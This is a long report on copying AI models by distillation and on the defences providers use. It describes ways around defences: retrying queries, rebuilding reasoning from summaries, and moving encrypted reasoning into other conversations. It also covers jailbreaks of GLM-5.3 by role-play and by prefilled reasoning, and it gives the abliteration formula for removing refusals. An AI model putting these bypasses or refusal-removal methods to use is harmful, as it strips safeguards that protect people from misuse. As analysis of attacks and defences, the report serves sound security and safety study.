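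$$\Delta(v \mid c) = \nabla \ell(\phi)\cdot\nabla \log q_\phi(v \mid c)$$

A positive value means that training on $v$ makes the proxy worse.

Computing this directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every step, which is far too slow. Fortunately for the defender, the same product is also the rate at which the proxy's log-probability for $v$ changes when its weights move in the direction $g = \nabla \ell(\phi)$, the direction that makes it worse at the task. So the defender makes a second copy of the proxy, shifts its weights by a small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction, and compares the two copies. In its simplest form, the approximation is

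$$\Delta(v \mid c) \approx \frac{\log q_{\phi + \epsilon g}(v \mid c) - \log q_{\phi}(v \mid c)}{\epsilon}$$

If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would probably do harm. The defender computes $g$ once in advance, and then two runs of a small model give $\Delta$ for the whole vocabulary.

At a temperature of 1, the rule multiplies the teacher's probability for each token by the ratio of the worsened proxy's probability to the original proxy's, raised to the power $\lambda/\epsilon$, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the teacher has just written "17 × 20 = 340," and has three possible next tokens (the numbers are invented):

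| Next token | Teacher | Proxy | Worsened proxy | Altered teacher, $\lambda/\epsilon = 20$ | Altered teacher, $\lambda/\epsilon = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "17", which starts the next product | 70% | 60.0% | 59.4% | 59% | 42% |
| "so" | 25% | 30.0% | 30.1% | 27% | 26% |
| "but", which starts a detour | 5% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 14% | 32% |

At the stronger setting, the teacher starts a detour about a third of the time instead of one time in twenty. A student trained on this text learns to take detours too. Some of the teacher's detours lead to wrong answers.

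Savani and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher was DeepSeek's 7B distillation of R1, the proxy was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The proxy and the student came from different companies, so the defender evidently doesn't need to know which model the copier is training. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that a setting that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 20% reduced the student's by about 40%. Raising the temperature instead would hurt the student much less for the same loss in the teacher's accuracy. Still, few companies could accept making their best model a fifth less accurate for paying customers.

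### Paraphrasing, poisoning and cutting

Jiang tested simpler defences, which alter an answer after the teacher model has generated it. In paraphrasing, another model rewords the answer. Poisoning replaces a share of the answers with convincing wrong ones. Throttling removes the reasoning or cuts the answer off at a set length.

The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model used in place of a commercial one. It answered 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 general requests. Jiang applied nine defences separately to the same saved answers and fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version. The last column of the table shows how far the teacher's own scores fall on average when the defence is on, as a measure of how much it harms honest users.

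| Defence | Student, MATH-500 | Student, HumanEval+ | Student, MT-Bench | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 0 |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% of answers poisoned | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 30% of answers poisoned | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
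| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Only removing the reasoning made a large difference, and only in mathematics. Scores on a test of 500 problems have a standard error of about two points, and HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so most of the other differences could be due to chance. MT-Bench scores fall steadily as poisoning increases, which is more convincing, but the decline is small. Jiang concludes that an answer that stays correct and keeps its meaning also keeps its value as training data.

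When 30% of the teacher's programming answers were meant to be wrong, its own HumanEval+ score fell by only 1.2%, because much of the deliberately wrong code still passed the tests. Poisoning the mathematics answers cut the teacher's score by 23.5%, but the student's score fell by barely a point. OpenThoughts had likewise found little benefit in discarding wrong answers.

These defences may have failed less completely than the results suggest, because none of the ten training runs included a test of the student before distillation. When Alibaba released Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it reported a score of 75.5% on the full test from which MATH-500 is drawn. Jiang's student scored 67.8% after training on undefended answers. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that this student had little mathematics to learn from this teacher. If so, no defence could have shown much effect.

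The one success is also hard to interpret. Removing the reasoning lowered the teacher's own MATH-500 score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang treats this as a trade-off of the defence, but the teacher had already produced its answer before the reasoning was removed, so the removal shouldn't have changed whether the answer was right. The removal may often have damaged the answer as well, in which case some of the student's collapse came from training on damaged answers. The result is consistent with other evidence that student models need worked solutions in mathematics, but the size of the effect is doubtful.

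### Attackers who do a little more

Jiang's copier asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Most tests of output perturbation assume the same, including the original test of antidistillation sampling. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim to have stopped distillation means little unless it specifies whom the defence stopped. They describe an attacker by three things:

- The query budget is the number of requests the attacker can send. Money, rate limits and account bans restrict it.
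- The data budget is the number of different prompts the attacker has. Good prompts are expensive to produce, so this can be much smaller than the query budget.
- The interface profile covers what the API accepts and returns, such as log-probabilities, summaries in place of reasoning, or a feature that lets the customer write the opening words of the model's answer.

They treat everything the attacker does on its own computers as free, since the provider has no control over it.

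To show why this matters, they repeated the GSM8K test of antidistillation sampling with the same models and 5,231 problems, changing one assumption at a time. They used only settings at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems.

The original test assumed that the copier would train on the collected text unaltered. At the stronger settings, this made the student worse than it was before training, but a copier who saw that result would not use the data. Basic cleaning of the text, which required no extra queries or knowledge of the defence, brought the student above its starting point at every setting.

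The test had also limited the copier to one query per problem. Libon and colleagues let the copier ask again when the teacher got a problem wrong. With twice as many queries as problems, the three mildest settings lost almost all their effect. An honest customer who needs a correct answer will ask again too. If the teacher succeeds 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, a customer needs $1/0.7 = 1.43$ attempts per problem on average, or about 7,500 queries for the 5,231 problems. There is no good reason to assume that a copier will send fewer. When the researchers gave the copier as many queries as they estimated an honest user would need, the student recovered nearly all its accuracy at the stronger settings as well. Stronger settings make the teacher less reliable, which justifies more retries, and those retries partly undo the defence.

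The last assumption was that the copier could not supply the start of the answer. Allowing this raised the student's accuracy by about another five points and, with enough queries, almost eliminated the defence's effect at every setting. DeepSeek's API offers this feature. Anthropic withdrew it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which Libon and colleagues interpret as a sign that providers already treat such interface details as security matters.

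Retrying works so well here partly because a copier can check the answer to a school mathematics problem. A copier would find it harder to tell which essays or legal summaries to request again. But attackers who adapted their methods have broken many earlier security defences that were first tested on attackers who didn't, including defences against images that fool classifiers, the copying of artists' styles and prompts that bypass a chatbot's safety training.

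### Reinforcement learning after distillation

All these tests measured the student right after it had trained on the teacher's answers, but companies usually train their models further. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) continued the training to see whether the damage lasted.

They first trained a range of models on the same questions, by distillation and by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy in almost every case, and using both in sequence worked better than using either alone. DeepSeek had found that distillation worked far better than reinforcement learning on its 32B model, but its teacher, R1, was much stronger than the 14B model that supplied most of the answers here. A copier who wants the best student therefore has good reason to use both methods.

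Javaheri and colleagues then distilled a very small student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from a teacher protected by antidistillation sampling at three strengths. The teacher lost 10%, 30% and 86% of its accuracy at these settings. Straight after distillation, the defence appeared to work. After reinforcement learning, however, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up with one trained on unaltered answers. They also outperformed a student trained by reinforcement learning alone, which means the poisoned data had helped the copier. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but it also made the teacher too inaccurate to be useful to customers. The researchers think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

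This recovery is plausible because reinforcement learning only needs the student to succeed occasionally. Suppose a defence halves a student's chance of solving a problem, from 40% to 20%. With 16 attempts per problem, as in DeepSeek's training, the chance that all of them fail rises from 0.03% to 2.8%. The student still gets a useful signal from nearly every problem, and it now trains on its own text rather than the teacher's distorted text.

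Javaheri and colleagues also examined the defence used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which show customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. They tested whether approximate working could be rebuilt from the summary and the final answer. The rebuilt working doesn't need to match the hidden trace; it only needs to give the student a useful starting point. They compared rebuilt working with full traces, using an open teacher whose traces they had and a 3B Llama model as the student. After reinforcement learning, rebuilt working improved the student about as much as the full traces did. They also ran the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and showed the results to the three companies, which agreed to publication.

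The students trained with reinforcement learning after distillation had at most 3 billion parameters, and the subject was again mathematics with checkable answers. In OpenAI's cybersecurity study, exact traces still helped at the largest computing budget, so summaries probably protect more at large scale than these small models suggest. For most other purposes, Javaheri and colleagues seem right that a defence is unlikely to work if it lets through enough to rebuild approximate reasoning. They suggest that defences that examine whole batches of requests may work better than those that alter single answers.

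### Locking the reasoning to its conversation

The leading providers have mostly not altered the text of their answers. One exception became public in March 2026, when the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked. According to Libon and colleagues, the code showed that the API silently added fake tool definitions to the instructions in some sessions. A student model trained on records of those sessions would presumably have learned about tools that don't exist. The leak also showed that Anthropic summarised the reasoning between tool calls.

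Leaving the reasoning out of replies was not enough to hide it. A model working on a long task needs its earlier reasoning at each new step. To avoid storing this reasoning, the provider encrypts it and gives it to the customer's program, which sends it back with the next request, as Tom's Hardware explains. Customers therefore held copies of reasoning that they couldn't read but the provider's models could. One method used in the July 2026 campaign against OpenAI was to move the encrypted reasoning into a different conversation and get a model there to write it out. OpenAI says nobody broke the encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations.

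Independent researchers found that some older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had weaker protections but could still read what each company's newer models had encrypted. The researchers reported the weakness, and the attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged it.

The fix is to make encrypted reasoning useless outside the conversation that produced it. With GPT-6.2, released in November, OpenAI ties the reasoning to the conversation's history. If anyone edits an earlier message, the API discards all later reasoning. Older models can no longer read GPT-6.2's reasoning either, according to OKDIARIO. Anthropic has made similar changes, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Its older models can't read reasoning from recent ones, and on Claude Sonnet 5.5 only the organisation that made the original request can reuse the reasoning.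 On Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts opened since 31 August can't change certain parts of the earlier conversation.

### Classifiers and account networks

A copier can also ask the model to reveal its reasoning, openly or in disguise. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse such requests, while still explaining their answers when a user has an ordinary reason to ask. Separate models called classifiers check inputs for extraction attempts and outputs for leaked reasoning. The output check includes the instructions a model sends to external tools, because a model could otherwise write its reasoning there (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

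Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier on its stronger models, including Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The company, quoted in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, calls the classifier roughly as robust as the system that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic had internal and external teams attack the filters, then closed the gaps they found.

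Other defences look for groups of accounts that use similar wording, pay in similar ways and send requests at the same rhythm, because a single request from a distillation campaign may look ordinary. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began. It also caps the usage of persistent offenders, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. OpenAI acts against a whole network at once and tells other providers how to recognise it.

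Bans and caps reduce what Libon and colleagues call the query budget. Their advantage over output perturbation is that the provider can apply them to suspected distillers without making the model worse for everyone else.

### What the reported reductions measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, gives early evidence that the new measures cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract from Claude by around 90 to 99%.

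Anthropic took this measurement on its own platform, so it can count only the extraction it recognises. Some copiers may have moved to another provider or to methods that Anthropic hasn't noticed yet. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new system.

The effect of a cut this size depends on the student. A copier who would otherwise have collected a million reasoning traces would get 10,000 to 100,000. That is plenty for a strong student like s1's, which needed 1,000, but far less than the 1.2 million examples OpenThoughts used for its 7B student. The new defences therefore most hinder copiers who need a lot of data, such as those with weaker base models.

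On 20 November, OpenAI published the average success rate of six attacker models it had used to try to extract protected reasoning. The models adapted their approach as they went.

| What the attackers tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

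*OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the test was black-box, meaning the attackers saw only the system's outputs. The comparison changed both the model and the safeguards, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI saw 16,000 extraction requests over two days in July. If each had the same chance of success as an attack in this test, the campaign would have collected 8,640 traces at a rate of 54.0%, far more than s1 needed, but only 32 at 0.2% and 144 at 0.9%. A copier could still build a dataset at the two lower rates by sending far more requests over a longer period, but the failures would make the campaign conspicuous, and account detection would have more time to find it.

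Neither company measured how capable a copier's student model can become despite the defences, which is what matters to a competitor. A provider could measure this by training student models on the data that still gets through, then continuing with reinforcement learning, as Javaheri and colleagues did.

### Costs to honest customers

Anthropic says its classifier has a false positive rate below 0.1%, so it could wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million honest requests it checks. If extraction attempts are rare, most blocked requests could still be honest. For example, if one request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt, a classifier that catches every attempt and wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest requests will block about ten honest requests for each extraction attempt. The true false positive rate may be well below 0.1%, and neither company has published the share of blocked requests that came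 from copiers.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before the model replies. The charge is meant to make repeated probing expensive, but honest customers also pay when the filters block their requests by mistake. Some developers have also had to adapt their software to the new rules on preserved reasoning. These rules cause problems for programs that shorten or rewrite old messages to keep long conversations manageable, because on GPT-6.2 an edit discards the reasoning that followed it.

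O'Shei, a developer, objects to hiding the reasoning at all. Customers pay for those tokens and need them to find out why an agent went wrong. The reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what the model is doing, but it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and someone who sees it can stop the agent before it deletes or breaks something. In 2024, OpenAI gave the same reason for wanting to monitor o1's raw reasoning. The company can still do so, but its customers see only summaries.

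The defences also cost providers money. Anthropic says it has turned away revenue from trillions of tokens. Competitors that screen customers less strictly could pick up some of that business, so a provider has a reason to want others to adopt the same defences.

### Visible answers and bought conversations

The deployed defences focus on reasoning because distillers value it most, but customers must still receive the answer, which for an agent includes the commands it runs and the files it changes. A copier can teach a model a good deal from visible output alone, as happened with the small student trained on GPT-5.6 Luna's. This doesn't trigger a classifier that looks for extraction attempts. The provider would have to detect the collection from its volume and pattern, and a patient buyer can keep both close to those of a busy software company.

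A copier can also avoid the provider's servers by buying logs of other people's conversations. Resellers and relay services pass their customers' requests to a model and return its replies, so they can read and store both. The logs contain real questions from many people, often with follow-up questions and corrections. Vicuna's developers got such conversations for free, but by 2026 data vendors were selling them to companies such as SenseTime.

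Most of the defences do not prevent training on purchased logs of a model's requests and responses. Most of the requests in these logs are legitimate, so there is no reason for a classifier to block them, and the buyer may have no account for the provider to close. In Libon and colleagues' framework, the buyer gets a large data budget without using any of its query budget.

The limits on reusing reasoning reduce what a buyer can get from logs. A log may contain encrypted reasoning along with the visible text, and before the repairs a buyer might have got a model to write that reasoning out. OpenAI says it closed a route that let someone recover another user's encrypted reasoning. A buyer of newer logs should therefore get only the answers, the summaries and the agents' actions. A watermark in the text could later show that a student model had trained on the logs, but not who had sold them.

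To keep copiers from getting its model's outputs, a provider has to control everyone who resells access. KultureGeek points out that protection also depends on cloud platforms and resellers, since copiers can switch to whichever is least vigilant. After the July campaign, OpenAI's next step was to extend the protections on its own service to the versions of its models that partners host. That helps with known partners, but an unauthorised relay service looks to the provider like an ordinary high-volume customer.

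## What happens to safeguards when a model is copied

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that unauthorised distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the protections that normally come with them. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that models built this way were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies build. OpenAI made the same argument in November. Both companies are right that a copy does not inherit the safeguards around the original model, such as filters and account bans. The evidence is more mixed on whether a copy keeps the safeguards trained into the model itself.

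### Trained and surrounding safeguards

Trained safeguards are behaviors that a model learns in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, such as refusing to write a computer virus, and they are part of its weights. Surrounding safeguards are the provider's other controls on how people use the model, including filtering requests and answers, monitoring traffic, banning accounts and, if necessary, withdrawing the model.

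Suppose a customer asks for help breaking into a hospital's network. A filter may block the request before the model receives it. If the request gets through, the model may refuse, and if the model complies, another filter may block the answer. The provider may also close the account of a customer who keeps trying. A student model on someone else's computer has at most one of these protections, the refusal. Distillation trains the student to produce the teacher's text, which can include refusals, but a blocked request gives the copier only an error message.

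The copier can build filters for its own service, but once it publishes the student's weights, people can run the model without those filters. If someone later finds a way around the model's refusals, the publisher can release a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it.

### Structured access

In *Structured Access* (2022), the governance researcher Toby Shevlane argued that, as a safety measure, developers should let people use a model without handing over the software, preferably through a cloud service. This lets the developer allow safe uses and prevent dangerous ones, as long as users can't get round the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering the model.

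Distillation lets customers reproduce much of what a model can do, although it doesn't let them modify the original. It also makes safe uses harder to separate from dangerous ones. For example, OpenAI's study of cyber skills looked at what student models learn from a teacher model's ordinary programming and defensive work, uses that a provider would want to allow.

Structured access protects better against copying when few people have access. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company gave access only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. This gave copiers far fewer chances to collect the model's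 outputs, but it also kept out most legitimate customers.

### How a student gains or loses refusals

A refusal is ordinary text, so a student model can learn it like any other answer. Gudibande and colleagues' ChatGPT imitations became less toxic in this way. *SafeSteer* (2026) shows that a developer can also transfer refusals selectively. The researchers altered the teacher until it refused nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless instructions. They then used on-policy distillation to pass on its safety behaviour, but the student did not start refusing harmless requests.

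Someone copying a model for its coding skills has little reason to collect refusals, since requests such as repairing a Python function rarely call for a refusal. Nearly all the campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 targeted coding agents, so their data probably contained few examples of Claude declining a dangerous task.

Cleaning the data removes many of the remaining refusals. GPT4All's developers deliberately deleted refusals from their data. Rejection sampling also removes them, even if nobody is looking for them, because a refusal doesn't solve the problem and so fails the check.

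A student that already refuses harmful requests may also lose some of that behavior, even if the copier doesn't intend it. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made several families of models better at following instructions but more likely to comply with harmful ones. The prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message, affected how much of their refusal behavior the students lost.

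### Comparing students with teachers

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. They sent it about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, designed to get a model to produce something it should refuse. They fine-tuned three small open-weight models on its replies, then tested them on 3,150 other prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

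| Model | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, the teacher | 3.1% | not applicable |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The increase for Llama could be due to chance, but the other two appeared again when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. All three students also lost about 5 to 8 points on school mathematics, which suggests that the training damaged other abilities as well as their refusals.

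The researchers partly blame o1-mini's more sophisticated replies. Another model classified 57% of the replies as simple refusals and 33% as borderline answers, which engaged with a sensitive subject without giving dangerous help. A small student model may learn to engage with such subjects without learning to withhold dangerous help. Removing the borderline answers from the training data lowered the rate of unsafe answers for two of the models.

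This experiment is good evidence that training a student on a teacher's refusals doesn't reliably give it the teacher's resistance to jailbreaks. But the students had already been through safety training, so they had existing safeguards that further training could weaken. The result might be different for a base model that had never learned to refuse.

Models distilled from reasoning models also gain some safeguards and lose others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares them with ordinary instruction-tuned models. In one test, the distilled models leaked private information 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the ordinary ones. But they were worse at telling harmless moral questions from harmful ones, and refused 32% of the harmless ones, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary models. As Schulman's argument predicts, they also rarely declined questions about events after their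 training data ended (8%).

Evidence from commercial models is harder to interpret. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a common jailbreaking technique on an updated version of DeepSeek's R1. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. American officials say that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on American outputs, so the result fits the providers' claim that copied models lose safeguards. But it doesn't show that distillation caused the weakness, because DeepSeek may have put less effort into safety training.

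### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. If safeguards can transfer this way, a student trained only on code written by Claude might acquire them, even without any refusals in its training data.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They instruct a teacher model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, one such teacher continued with 654, 823, 571 and 298. A program discards every answer that contains anything besides numbers in the requested format. The researchers then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists. When they ask this student for its favourite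 animal, it often names the owl.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats. A student trained by updating all its weights named the cat 3% of the time, while one trained with the smallest version of LoRA named it 87% of the time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA. Feng and colleagues disagree, because they produced it without LoRA by using far more data.

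Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on the two models starting from the same weights. In a simplified version, let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how much each output changes with each weight. One training step towards the teacher's output, using squared error and step size $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

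$$\delta = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta$$

and the overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, so training on the teacher's numbers can't move the student away from the teacher's change in weights, even though the numbers contain no references to owls. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, and the guarantee no longer holds.

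Experiments have mostly found little transfer of a teacher's animal preference between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports six tests, covering three animals and both directions between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. The largest increase in how often the student named the animal was 1.3 percentage points, and in four tests the student named it less often than before. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker than within the same model. They used small models and counted how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

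| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The same pattern appears when the trait is a skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student based on the same Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on the answers, though it remained far behind the teacher. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control's 9.3%.

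A preference can pass from one model to a different one more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work that attributes this to subtle clues in the text, which human readers and language models can often spot. A student model from another company can learn from these clues because they are part of the text's meaning.

Claude's values are therefore unlikely to reach a Chinese company's model through unrelated code. Anthropic has never published Claude's base weights, so other companies have to start from different ones. They can still teach a student some of Claude's caution by training it on text in which Claude refuses or explains its concerns. Hidden transfer is more plausible within a single company, where teacher and student often share a base model, and it could carry flaws as well as safeguards. But most of these experiments test a preference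 for a particular animal, which is much simpler than a habit of refusing dangerous requests on thousands of subjects.

### GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. The screening and monitoring could protect Zhipu's own service, but not a downloaded copy of the model.

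In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3's trained refusals gave limited protection on their own. The model refused direct requests for harmful material about as often as Anthropic's models did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. But testers got past the refusals 64% of the time by asking the model to play an autonomous attacker, and 92% of the time by writing the start of its reasoning for it.

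Fasano and colleagues say these attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison favours Claude because the Claude results include the protections of Anthropic's API. Anthropic no longer lets customers write the opening of its newer models' answers, whereas anyone with GLM-5.3's weights can do this with that model.

The researchers also removed the refusals directly, with a technique called abliteration. In its usual form, someone runs the model on harmful and harmless requests and compares the average hidden vectors. The difference gives a direction $r$, scaled to length 1, that is associated with refusing. The person then edits the weight matrices $W$ so that they no longer produce anything in that direction:

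$$W' = W - r r^{\top} W$$

If a layer used to output (3, 2) and $r$ is (1, 0), the edited layer outputs (0, 2). After this edit, GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests but could still do most of its normal work (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The edit requires the weights but no knowledge of where the model's skills came from, so it works just as well on an open-weight model trained without distillation.

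Evaluators largely agree that GLM-5.3 is good at cyberattacks. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity and placed it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once and refused none of the tasks.

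The origin of these skills is much less certain. The Tribune reports that Anthropic cited Zhipu in October as a company that had extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. Reuters, in The Straits Times, says only that Zhipu "attempted" to distil Claude while developing the model. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Zhipu says that it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from more reinforcement learning and from artificial training environments.

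Zhipu did collect outputs from American models, and the traffic Anthropic counted in June and July came shortly before the launch. The NSA, CISA and FBI say in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that Zhipu had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. Some of the advisory's details are unreliable, though. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until that September. They also repeat the claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5, which is hard to believe given K3's timetable.

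Even if the totals are right, they don't show that the data produced GLM-5.3's skill at hacking. Most of the exchanges Anthropic saw were for cleaning up reasoning traces, and Zhipu abandoned its attempt to collect cybersecurity answers from Fable 5. Moonshot had sent Claude several times as many requests as Zhipu, yet its Kimi K3 completed none of the tasks in a test of taking full control of a program, while GLM-5.3 completed 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. Zhipu credits reinforcement learning, which suits this kind of task because an exploit either works or fails.

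CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3's capabilities and Anthropic's logs of Zhipu's requests together make it plausible that outputs from American models helped. Only Zhipu is in a position to find out how much, by training the same base model with and without those outputs.

### Whether open models would have caught up anyway

Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic expected Mythos Preview's abilities to spread to other models because AI was improving quickly. If so, stopping distillation would only delay capable open-weight models. Developers had already taught R1-Zero and MAI-Thinking-1 to reason without using another model's reasoning traces.

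The size of the gap supports this view. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. GLM-5.3 was also about four months behind the leaders, which seems to continue the trend. Chinese models may even have been ahead in some areas. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) disputed the White House's claim that distilled models are always inferior and pointed to GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills. If a student outperforms its teachers, it must have got some of its ability elsewhere. Still, distillation may have helped Chinese companies keep up.

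Even if a developer trained an open-weight model entirely on its own data, no provider would monitor the model's users, and anyone could remove its refusals. The decision to publish the weights therefore matters more for safety than whether the model learned from Claude.

A delay can still be valuable. Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. If distillation shortened such a head start from six months to four, defenders would lose a third of their time to find and repair flaws with each new generation of models. The value of a few months depends on the danger. Software companies can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, but preparing for a new pathogen can take years. The same delay would therefore do much less to protect people from a model that could help design a pathogen.

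## Contracts, intellectual property and sanctions

A provider that can't block a copier can sue or ask a government to act. Its clearest claim is for breach of contract, because customers agree to terms of service that forbid training a competing model. Claims under copyright, trade-secret and computer-misuse law are less certain, and a provider needs them most against copiers who never agreed to its terms.

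### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's terms for ordinary users forbid using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Its business agreement has a similar ban but allows a "Permitted Exception". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Customers also may not help anyone else train a competing model, or resell access without Anthropic's approval.

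A hospital that uses Claude's answers to train a small model for sorting its own letters is probably not competing with Anthropic, but a company that sells a coding assistant trained on Claude's answers probably is. It is much less clear whether a university competes with a provider by giving a model away.

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. The company ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on disc under a licence that banned commercial use. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an American appeals court enforced the licence against a buyer who resold the listings online, even though it assumed that the database had no copyright protection. The court noted that the licence would not bind someone who found the disc in the street.

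People who download other users' ChatGPT conversations, as Vicuna's developers did, are in much the same position as the finder. A reseller's customers are too, because their contract is with the reseller. The provider can sue the reseller, and perhaps also a buyer who knowingly persuaded the reseller to break its contract, but it must first identify them. A customer who signs up with the provider under a false name is still bound by its terms, though the breach is harder to prove.

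Anthropic would also recover little money for a simple breach. Its terms exclude lost profits and limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a copier who had spent $200,000 in that time would owe at most another $200,000. California law, which governs most of these contracts, doesn't let a company cap its liability for fraud, so the fake accounts could expose a copier to larger claims. Most customers outside Europe must take disputes to an arbitrator in San Francisco, although either side can still ask a court to order the other to stop. In practice, Anthropic's most useful contractual right is to suspend an account without going to court.

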